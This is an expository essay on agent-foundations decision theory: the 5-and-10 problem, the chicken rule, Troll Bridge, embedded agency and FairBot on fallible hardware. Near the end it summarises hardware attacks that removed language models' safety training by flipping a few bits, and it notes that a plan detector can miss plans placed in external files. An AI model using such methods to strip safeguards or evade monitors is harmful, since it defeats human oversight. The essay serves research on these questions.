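To see why the chicken rule works, suppose again that PA proves S. PA also proves that an agent who takes the ten gets $10, not $0, so PA proves that A won't take the ten. The rule then makes A take the ten and collect $10, which makes S false. We can therefore no longer derive S from □S, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. As long as PA proves only truths, A never has to use the rule.

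Benson-Tilsen didn't find this fully satisfactory, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. It also isn't clear that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The check covers proofs of every length, so the agent needs an oracle. And if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that A takes neither note, and A would take whichever note it checked first, whatever its value.

Another repair is to control the search order. Benson-Tilsen considered an agent that asks an oracle about one possible payoff at a time for each action and records the first payoff that PA can prove. His theorem covers every order of questions. Leaving ties aside, it implies that the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it asks about for the ten is below both $5 and the first payoff it asks about for the five. If it first asks whether the ten pays $0 and whether the five pays $5, it takes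 the five. If it first asks whether the ten pays $7, it takes the ten.

The only order that is safe in every such world is to ask first whether each action brings the best possible payoff. A spurious proof would then make an action look best instead of worthless, so the agent would take it and PA would have proved something false. Benson-Tilsen regards this as another form of the chicken rule. This order also depends on the oracle, because an agent with a limited search can't tell whether PA doesn't prove a payoff or the search just hasn't reached the proof.

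A third proposal, which readers discussed under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, hides A's source code from its theorem prover. PA then can't prove what A will do, so the argument can't start. But one commenter observed that this restores the barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. An agent that can't see its own code also can't find copies of itself, as Slepnev's agent could.

Finally, the agent can explore by choosing an action at random a small fraction of the time, and so learn from experience what taking the ten pays. But some actions are disastrous, and an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and explores 1% of the time acts at random about ten times a day.

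A less obvious problem with exploration is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random. *Embedded Agency* describes an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An occasional unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so the applicant learns from exploration that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would see a consistent policy of stealing in the code and hire somebody else. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar case, in which an agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever note the agent tries. The agent learns that the ten always pays slightly more, settles on it, and misses the larger reward.

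### The case that real agents have nothing to fear

On one reading, this problem is an artefact of the model. It arises because A treats "if A() = ten then U() = 0" as information about what it would get by taking the ten, when in logic the sentence means only that A doesn't take the ten or the payoff is 0. When people ask what would happen if they took the ten, they mean something else. The derivation also requires A to know its exact code and the order of its search, and no human or trained network knows either about itself.

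A critic in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* went further, objecting that "If S is provable, I take the five" is true of an agent programmed to look for a proof of S, but that such an agent isn't trying to maximise anything. The critic suspected that the argument conflates S having a proof with the agent finding one. This is a fair complaint about informal versions of the argument, but Benson-Tilsen's theorem answers it for one class of agents. These agents don't look for S in particular, and they take the five under many different orderings of the questions they consider.

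The fault also depends on comparing actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein pointed out that an agent avoids the fault if it takes any action that provably pays at least $7. It needs a proof only about the action it takes, so the proof's premise, that the agent takes that action, is true. Realistic agents rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is best, so the problem might seem to disappear in more realistic models.

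But Fallenstein then considered an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better. This design is much more plausible and is close to the one Fallenstein and Soares later used for successors. Suppose the fallback is to take the ten. If the agent proves "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 1", it takes the five, which makes the claim about the ten vacuously true. Having to compare its choice with an action it won't take is enough to bring the fault back.

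### The case that the gap is general

The other reading is that logic only reveals a difficulty faced by any agent that can predict its own choice. Such an agent needs an account of what would happen if it chose differently, and the usual tools don't provide one.

Probability theory, for instance, defines the chance of a payoff given an action as the chance of both together divided by the chance of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, this is zero divided by zero. A little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't make the answer sensible. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the agent gives this a one-in-a-million chance. When it evaluates going right, it considers only the cases in which its circuits are damaged, and concludes that going right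 would be terrible. If it avoids going right because of that conclusion, its reasoning is faulty even though it uses no proofs about itself.

*Two Major Obstacles* finds the same fault in an agent that relies on a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The bet is void if the agent takes the five. The agent goes by the market price and takes the five, so the trader gets its stake back and can place the same bet the next day without ever being shown to be wrong.

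A commenter replied that this example is easy to fix. PA quickly proves the payoff of taking the ten, so a market that gives probability 1 to everything already proved will get the answer right. The difficulty then arises only when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, which is the case for nearly all decisions real agents make. The rich trader is also a worst case. Another participant expected such cases to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but admitted that this was a difficult question.

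### Troll Bridge

The most striking argument for the second reading comes from a decision problem in Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll under the bridge will blow it up, and the payoff is −10.

In the first version, the agent acts on proofs, and the dumb reason for crossing is that its logic is inconsistent. Demski doesn't blame the agent for refusing to cross, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent and therefore can't prove that the bridge is safe. But he is bothered that it proves the bridge *would* blow up if it crossed.

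The second version is more troubling because the agent weighs probabilities and could cross as a calculated risk. Its beliefs follow the rules of logic, so it is certain of whatever it can prove. If it assigns probability zero to an action, its probabilistic chicken rule makes it take that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, or stays put if the two values are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

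1. Suppose L is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crossed either because crossing had the higher expected value or because of the chicken rule.
3. It is certain of L, so it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Crossing did not have the higher expected value.
4. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, the troll blew up the bridge, and the payoff was −10.
5. Therefore, if L is provable, L is true. The agent can prove this much by reading its own code.
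6. By Löb's theorem, L is provable. The agent is certain of L and stays put.

If the agent's logic is consistent, it never assigns probability zero to crossing, so the troll would have let it across. If the agent had put the chance of an explosion at one in a million, crossing would have been worth about 9.99998 on average. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross, because it is certain the explosion would happen.

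The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls, but it can also lead them to reject a safe crossing. An earlier mathematical version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, locates the mistake in the step from the action back to its cause. The agent supposes that it crosses and infers something about the reasoning that must have made it cross. This inference is logically valid, but when we ask what crossing would lead to, we normally hold fixed whatever came before the choice and look only at what comes after.

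### Objections to the troll

Some readers thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. One summarized it this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously mad. He compared it to the reasoning of a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger, but decides against it because only bad players endanger their queens, and a bad player would bungle the checkmate.

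Under questioning he gave up part of this comparison, conceding that if a move looks bad on independent grounds, it is reasonable to expect more bad moves from whoever makes it. He still thought it crazy to call a move bad only because bad moves would follow, while expecting those later moves only because the first one is bad. He was willing to see the proof-based agent as sane, but thought the probabilistic agent's reasoning was circular in this way, since nothing outside the argument suggests that crossing is dumb.

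The troll is a more serious weakness, because it reacts to why the agent crosses and most of the world doesn't. Troll Bridge therefore isn't a fair world in the sense that Demski and colleagues' theorem about self-trust requires. The troll also has to be tailored to the agent. When a reader objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default, Demski answered that one can change the troll to match. He described this as judging each decision theory by a standard of dumbness that its own supporters should accept. Some supporters of proof-based agents don't accept it, and say that the agent is right to treat PA's consistency as depending on its action. Demski considers this the crux of the dispute.

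Another commenter objected that an agent unsure of its own logic would see good odds and cross. Demski replied that once such an agent finds the argument for L, it becomes certain of L. This reply requires the agent to find the argument, so "provable" now has to mean "provable within the agent's search", and the argument needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem, like Critch's. Demski claims that an agent based on logical induction might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. He leaves out the proof of this claim, so it is weaker evidence than the six steps above.

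A reader also suggested that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the dangerous argument. Demski pointed out that the argument is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs about everything else are still poor. He prefers agents that learn from experience what their actions lead to, and keep those expectations even where a proof contradicts them. Such an agent can cross, but it sometimes disregards a valid proof.

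### Learners that never try

In ordinary machine learning, the closest analogue of a spurious proof is a learner that gives up on an option too soon. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays $5 every time, and the other pays $20 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $10. The learner tries each once and happens to get nothing from the second. If it always picks the machine with the better average so far, it will play the first one forever.

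As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent rates the better option too low to choose it, so it doesn't get the evidence that would change that rating. The trader in the logical inductor survives for the same reason. Random exploration and optimism help in all these cases. A learner that starts by expecting $50 from each machine will keep trying the second one for a while after a bad result, much as Benson-Tilsen's agent is safe if it checks the best payoff first.

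The comparison fails in two ways. First, the learner's belief about the second machine is false, and a few more tries would probably correct it, whereas the agent's own choice makes S true. Second, the learner was unlucky, whereas A necessarily reaches S once its search order is fixed. Demski makes the same distinction about the bridge. If a troll blew up the bridge whenever a reinforcement learner crossed in order to explore, the learner might never learn to cross. But a learner that initially expected the bridge to be safe would cross because it expected a good result, and would keep crossing. He concludes that Troll Bridge is mainly about agents that reason logically.

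The fault therefore gives a mixed result on the robustness test. Its general form, which doesn't depend on proofs, is the danger that an agent's low opinion of an action will keep that opinion from being corrected. Learners face this danger too, but little of the credit for identifying it belongs to the study of proof-based agents. As a commenter on *Open problems regarding counterfactuals* noted, the problem of exploration already arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. Studying proof-based agents did reveal the certainty that comes from Löb's theorem, but that certainty disappears in a learner that proves nothing about itself.

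Simple learners such as Q-learning also avoid the general gap. Q-learning never estimates how likely it is to take an action, so it never has to reason from a premise it believes to be false. In effect, it treats its action as an input from outside the world, as AIXI does. This works for slot machines, but less well for the applicant with the readable source code, who has to consider what other people can foresee about the choice.

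People seem to handle both kinds of case. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 can still ask what taking the $5 would be like, and may come up with something absurd, such as having gone blind. *Embedded Agency* observes that this does no harm, because the $5 is the worse option anyway. But an agent that is sure of taking the $5 and has equally absurd expectations about the $10 could reject the better option, and we don't know how people avoid this. The commenter on *Open problems* suggested that they avoid it partly because the world is regular enough to make simple guesses about untried actions fairly reliable, but added that people sometimes have to experiment.

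## What changes when the agent is a physical machine

The agents discussed so far reason by proof, probability or experience, but nearly all of them run on computers that never fail. Taken literally, the objection that real agents are built differently is about the machines those agents run on, which do fail.

### What program text leaves out

Putting the agent's code inside the world program was already a step towards realism. In 2014 MIRI released Botworld, a simulated world for studying agents of this kind, and gave the example of heat causing errors in an agent's memory. An agent like AIXI, which only exchanges signals with its world, cannot understand such an event, because nothing in its model of the world corresponds to its own computation. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives the example of people updating an agent's code to make it more efficient, which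 neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict, even in principle.

Slepnev's agent A() can handle some hardware faults. If a robot's motors are wired backwards and the world program U() describes this, A() can prove that answering "right" sends the robot left, so it answers "right" when going left is better.

A robot running A() may not do what A() returns. In PA, "A() = left" is a claim about what a program computes, and no physical event can make it false, just as melting a calculator doesn't change 7 × 8. If heat flips a bit halfway through the proof search, the robot may go right even though "A() = left" is still a theorem. A designer could also describe the faulty machine in U(), as one that usually does what A() returns, but A() would then have to work out how far its answer controls that machine.

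In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons, and he can hold the whole game in his head without thinking about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. AIXI resembles Alexei. A() is somewhere between the two because it has to reason about itself, as Emmy does, but starts with a complete description of its world.

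An agent that knows its machine may fail can't be certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the five-and-ten problem can still arise despite this uncertainty, within the likely case where the machine works. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its machine works, and on that assumption has a spurious proof that the $10 note is worth nothing. If it expects the full $10 in the other 5% of cases, it values the note at 0.05 × 10 = $0.50 and still takes the $5.

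### A mind smaller than its world

A computer with 8 billion bits of memory would need all of them to record the state of its own memory, leaving none to describe the rest of the world. Self-reference doesn't remove this limit. A program can reconstruct its source code from a short set of instructions, but the source code doesn't include the temperature of the chip or the charge in each memory cell.

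An agent smaller than its world can't store a fully accurate description of it. This undermines theories of learning in which an agent, like AIXI, rules out possible worlds from a list, because those theories normally assume that the true world is on the list.

Some guarantees survive. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the learner's predictions never fall behind those of any hypothesis on its list by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the hypothesis's initial weight. But the learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the learner starts at even odds, ten more heads than tails will make it favour the first hypothesis by about 58 to 1, and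 ten more tails than heads will make it favour the second just as strongly. Leads of this size are common in a thousand tosses of a fair coin, and they keep reversing as the tosses continue, so the learner will swing between the two false hypotheses forever.

A() avoids the difficulty because its designer gives it the true world program, U(). The theorems about A() therefore describe an agent for which someone has already worked out what the world is like. If one line of U() is wrong, every proof A() finds may be valid but describe a world that doesn't exist.

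Demski and Garrabrant, like Yudkowsky, defend using models that nobody could run, but they add that whatever makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing under study. Their example is AIXI, which helps to explain the part of real agency that roughly consists of weighing hypotheses, though an agent inside its world also faces other kinds of problems. The same qualification applies to unbounded analysis in general. Unlimited computing power is a harmless simplification for chess, where the board is always smaller than the computer, but a riskier one in a theory of agents that have to be smaller than the world they think about.

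### When the world computes the agent

Orseau and Ring tried to put the machine itself into the model, in two steps.

They first moved the agent's code and memory into the world, where the world can rewrite both, though a separate and unlimited computer still runs the code. This change alone rules out an agent that learns to do as well as every other agent in every world. For any agent, there is a world that detects its code and never rewards it, while always rewarding every other agent.

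They then removed the separate computer, so that the world does the agent's thinking as well. How fast the agent thinks, and whether it goes on thinking at all, now depends on the world. The value of an agent's future, given its history so far, is

> V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = sum over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the complete state of the agent at time t, ρ is the probability that the world puts the agent in that state next, u measures how well things are going, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some fixed length. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations, because both are now just ways the agent's state and the world affect each other.

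Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. A designer chooses the initial pattern in one square, and part of that pattern is the agent's "heart". The agent scores 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy it. Suppose an agent's value is its expected average score over the first 100 steps. A pattern whose heart always lasts 40 steps has a value of 0.40. Another pattern dodges gliders and survives all 100 steps half the time, but otherwise dies after 10. Its value is 0.55, so it is the better agent.

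Unlike A(), the agent in this model can die, and no fixed line separates it from its surroundings. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and πₜ then describes only whichever part of the world we use to judge how the agent is doing. Orseau and Ring point out that the model makes it possible to formally discuss questions such as where an agent ends or what it means for an agent to die.

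The model leaves out how the agent should reason. Orseau and Ring write that only whoever writes the starting program makes a genuine choice, and that their framework avoids self-reference by calculating each program's value and picking the program with the highest. The winning program may or may not reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the world, and an agent inside the world can't step out to do the same calculation. Slepnev's question of how an agent can work out from inside what depends on its own answer therefore remains open. Orseau and Ring also admit that we know very little about ρ, which stands for the whole universe.

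Fallenstein and Soares put a proof-based agent into a simplified version of this model. They gave the agent a probability that the boundary between it and the world is about to break down, so that "observe, then run the code" no longer describes what happens next. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of such a breakdown, with an outcome worth 0.1, and otherwise leads to a successor whose next action is worth 0.8. The action is then worth 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.786.

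The Löbian obstacle still applies in full when the hardware can fail. Allowing for a breakdown changes the sum, but to put a lower limit on its second part, the parent still has to prove that its successor's proofs can be trusted. Replacing the theorem prover with a different kind of reasoner removed the obstacle, but making the hardware fallible does not, so the obstacle depends on how the agent reasons rather than on what it is made of.

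This model of hardware lacks detail, though. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent already has a definition of the chance of a breakdown and of the value of what follows, but they never say how it would calculate either. Yudkowsky had already warned against adding an undefined term for damage to the agent's own hardware, which is almost exactly what they do.

Botworld was more concrete, because people could run it. Its robots move around a grid, and their processors are part of the world, so one robot can read another's program. A game in Botworld could have a second robot deliver something valuable only to a robot that has rewritten itself into the smallest program that does nothing. A robot that stays still but keeps its old program would get nothing. An agent that thinks it affects the world only through its output signals cannot represent the difference. MIRI used Botworld to illustrate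 problems rather than solve them, and a later post, *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, calls it useful but "pretty complex".

### FairBot on a machine that can fail

FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, is simple enough for us to calculate what a hardware fault costs. Suppose FairBot proves that its opponent's program returns "cooperate". The proof is correct, but the opponent's machine defects by fault with probability p. Under the payoffs used earlier, FairBot gets 2 points if the machine works and 0 if it doesn't, so on average it gets

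> 2(1 − p)

Two players who both defect get 1 point each, so mutual cooperation is better as long as p, the probability that the machine fails, is below one half. Cooperation gives each player an average of 1.98 points if the machine fails 1% of the time and 1.6 if it fails 20% of the time. If faults can also turn an intended defection into cooperation, players who both try to defect get 1 + 2p each on average, and cooperation is better only if p is below one quarter. In both cases, the advantage of cooperating shrinks gradually as p rises, so rare faults barely affect it.

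The proof establishes what the source code computes. It applies to the machine only if we add the premise that the machine carries out that code, and without this premise it doesn't support even a weaker conclusion about the machine. FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on the same premise. If the opponent's owner has added a switch that reverses the program's answer, FairBot's proof about the program is still valid, but FairBot gets 0 and the owner gets 3.

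If we give FairBot an accurate description of the machine, for example as a program that cooperates with probability 0.999999 and otherwise defects, PA can't prove that the opponent cooperates, because sometimes it doesn't. FairBot therefore defects. If both players do this, a one-in-a-million chance of a fault lowers each player's score from almost 2 points to 1.

A less demanding FairBot solves this problem. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least 90%. Suppose two such agents run on machines that turn 5% of intended cooperations into defections, and their descriptions of each other include this fault rate.

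1. If the first agent proves that the second meets the 90% standard, its program chooses to cooperate.
2. Its machine then cooperates 95% of the time, so the first agent meets the standard too.
3. The same holds with the agents exchanged. So if PA proves that both meet the standard, they do.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both meet it.

Both programs choose to cooperate, and each player gets 1.95 points on average. (The average is above 2 × 0.95 because a player's own fault occasionally earns it 3 points.) The standard has to allow for how often the machines fail. If they failed 15% of the time, neither could meet it and both would defect, even though cooperation would still have earned each player 1.85 points on average.

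Cooperation by proof is therefore robust to random faults, once we state the result in terms of probabilities. But we can only get the 5% by measurement, not by proving theorems. The figure is also unreliable for a machine whose owner gains by tampering with it, since the owner can install the switch after the machine has passed every test.

Fallenstein and Soares, like Yudkowsky, thought logic was better suited to reasoning about source code than about the physical environment. A proof about a successor's code would be valuable, but someone would still have to check by other means that the successor's machine runs that code.

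### Can we study agency apart from what it is made of?

Altair would say most of these complications belong to another subject. In *Agent foundations*, he argues that agency is substrate-independent, as computation is. A calculation is the same whether gears or transistors carry it out, and Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without inventing the transistor. People designed the first general-purpose programming languages before there were machines to run them, and have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building the computers. He concedes that researchers don't yet know which substrate-independent thing agency is.

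The anonymous critic who wanted experiments also disputed this comparison. Computation has an elegant theory, but it may be an exception, since nobody has managed to formalise many other intuitive concepts neatly. Assuming that agency will turn out like computation therefore assumes the conclusion. The critic added that even with computation, we can't always tell from a theorem when it matters in practice. For example, a proof that an algorithm's running time grows slowly is of little use if the algorithm takes a trillion years on the smallest problem.

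*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* suggests a way to make the dispute more precise. Its model is Kant's attempt to show that no proof of God's existence could work, by listing every level at which one could define God and arguing that none of the definitions has enough content. The post doesn't carry out a similar refutation, and a note at the top warns that it is in an incoherent state during a major revision. But its comparison with computation is useful by itself. We can define computation at four levels:

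1. What an idealised computer can calculate at all, given unlimited time.
2. How the time required grows with the size of the problem.
3. What anyone can feasibly calculate in our universe.
4. What a particular object, such as a chip or a brain, calculates.

The third level is the important one for this argument. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the first finishes in a millisecond and the second in about 40 trillion years. The step counts are mathematical, but it is a fact about our universe that we can't escape them by building a faster machine. In a different universe, a computer could do its first step in one second, its second in half a second,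 its third in a quarter, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, and the original FairBot, which searches through proofs of every length, would be practical.

The question of whether agency is substrate-independent is probably too broad, because it combines three claims. The argument that two FairBots cooperate doesn't depend on chips or neurons, and it holds in any universe with the same mathematics. But physics determines whether anyone can run FairBot, and the condition of a particular machine determines whether it carries out the action FairBot's code returns. Altair may be right about the first claim but still has to consider the other two.

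In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, Matt Farr and colleagues (2025) raise the same issue about trained networks. They criticise AI safety methods that look for unsafe behaviour in a network's internal structure, because they think these methods assume that the structure will stay roughly the same as AI improves. They use "substrate" to mean everything about a system except its task, including how it reasons as well as its hardware. In their example, a cash register's task is addition, and its substrate is its base-10 method together with its gears.

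One of their worries is that an agent has no fixed boundary. Suppose researchers build a detector that recognises plans inside a language model. If a company then connects the model to external files and tools, part of the plan may be in the files, which the detector doesn't check. They also describe a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a programmable chip that could distinguish two tones. Some of the circuit's parts had no connection to the path between input and output, but the circuit needed them because it relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. Anyone who looked only at the wiring diagram would have concluded that those parts could be safely removed.

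This argument is aimed at people who study existing networks, and it doesn't clearly count against abstract theory. If the structure of AI systems keeps changing, a theory that doesn't depend on that structure should last longer, which is much of why it appeals to Altair. But someone still has to show that each new system satisfies the theory's assumptions, because a tidy description of a machine can omit the part that makes it work, as happened with Thompson's circuit.

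Researchers have also used hardware faults to change how trained networks behave. Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit number, and flipping one particular bit can multiply a weight by 65,536, turning 0.1 into about 6,554. In a 2024 attack, researchers removed the safety training of language models by flipping fewer than 25 bits. In 2025, an attack called GPUHammer flipped bits in a graphics card by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory until charge leaked between them. It reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition networks, which had ranged from 56% to 80%, to below 0.1%. The same technique flipped eight bits on one type of card and none on two others, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the networks alone.

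Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits. On the vulnerable card, it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows the network by 3% to 10%, and the manufacturer leaves it switched off by default. Engineers can therefore make a machine behave more like its program, but a proof about the program doesn't show whether they have done so.
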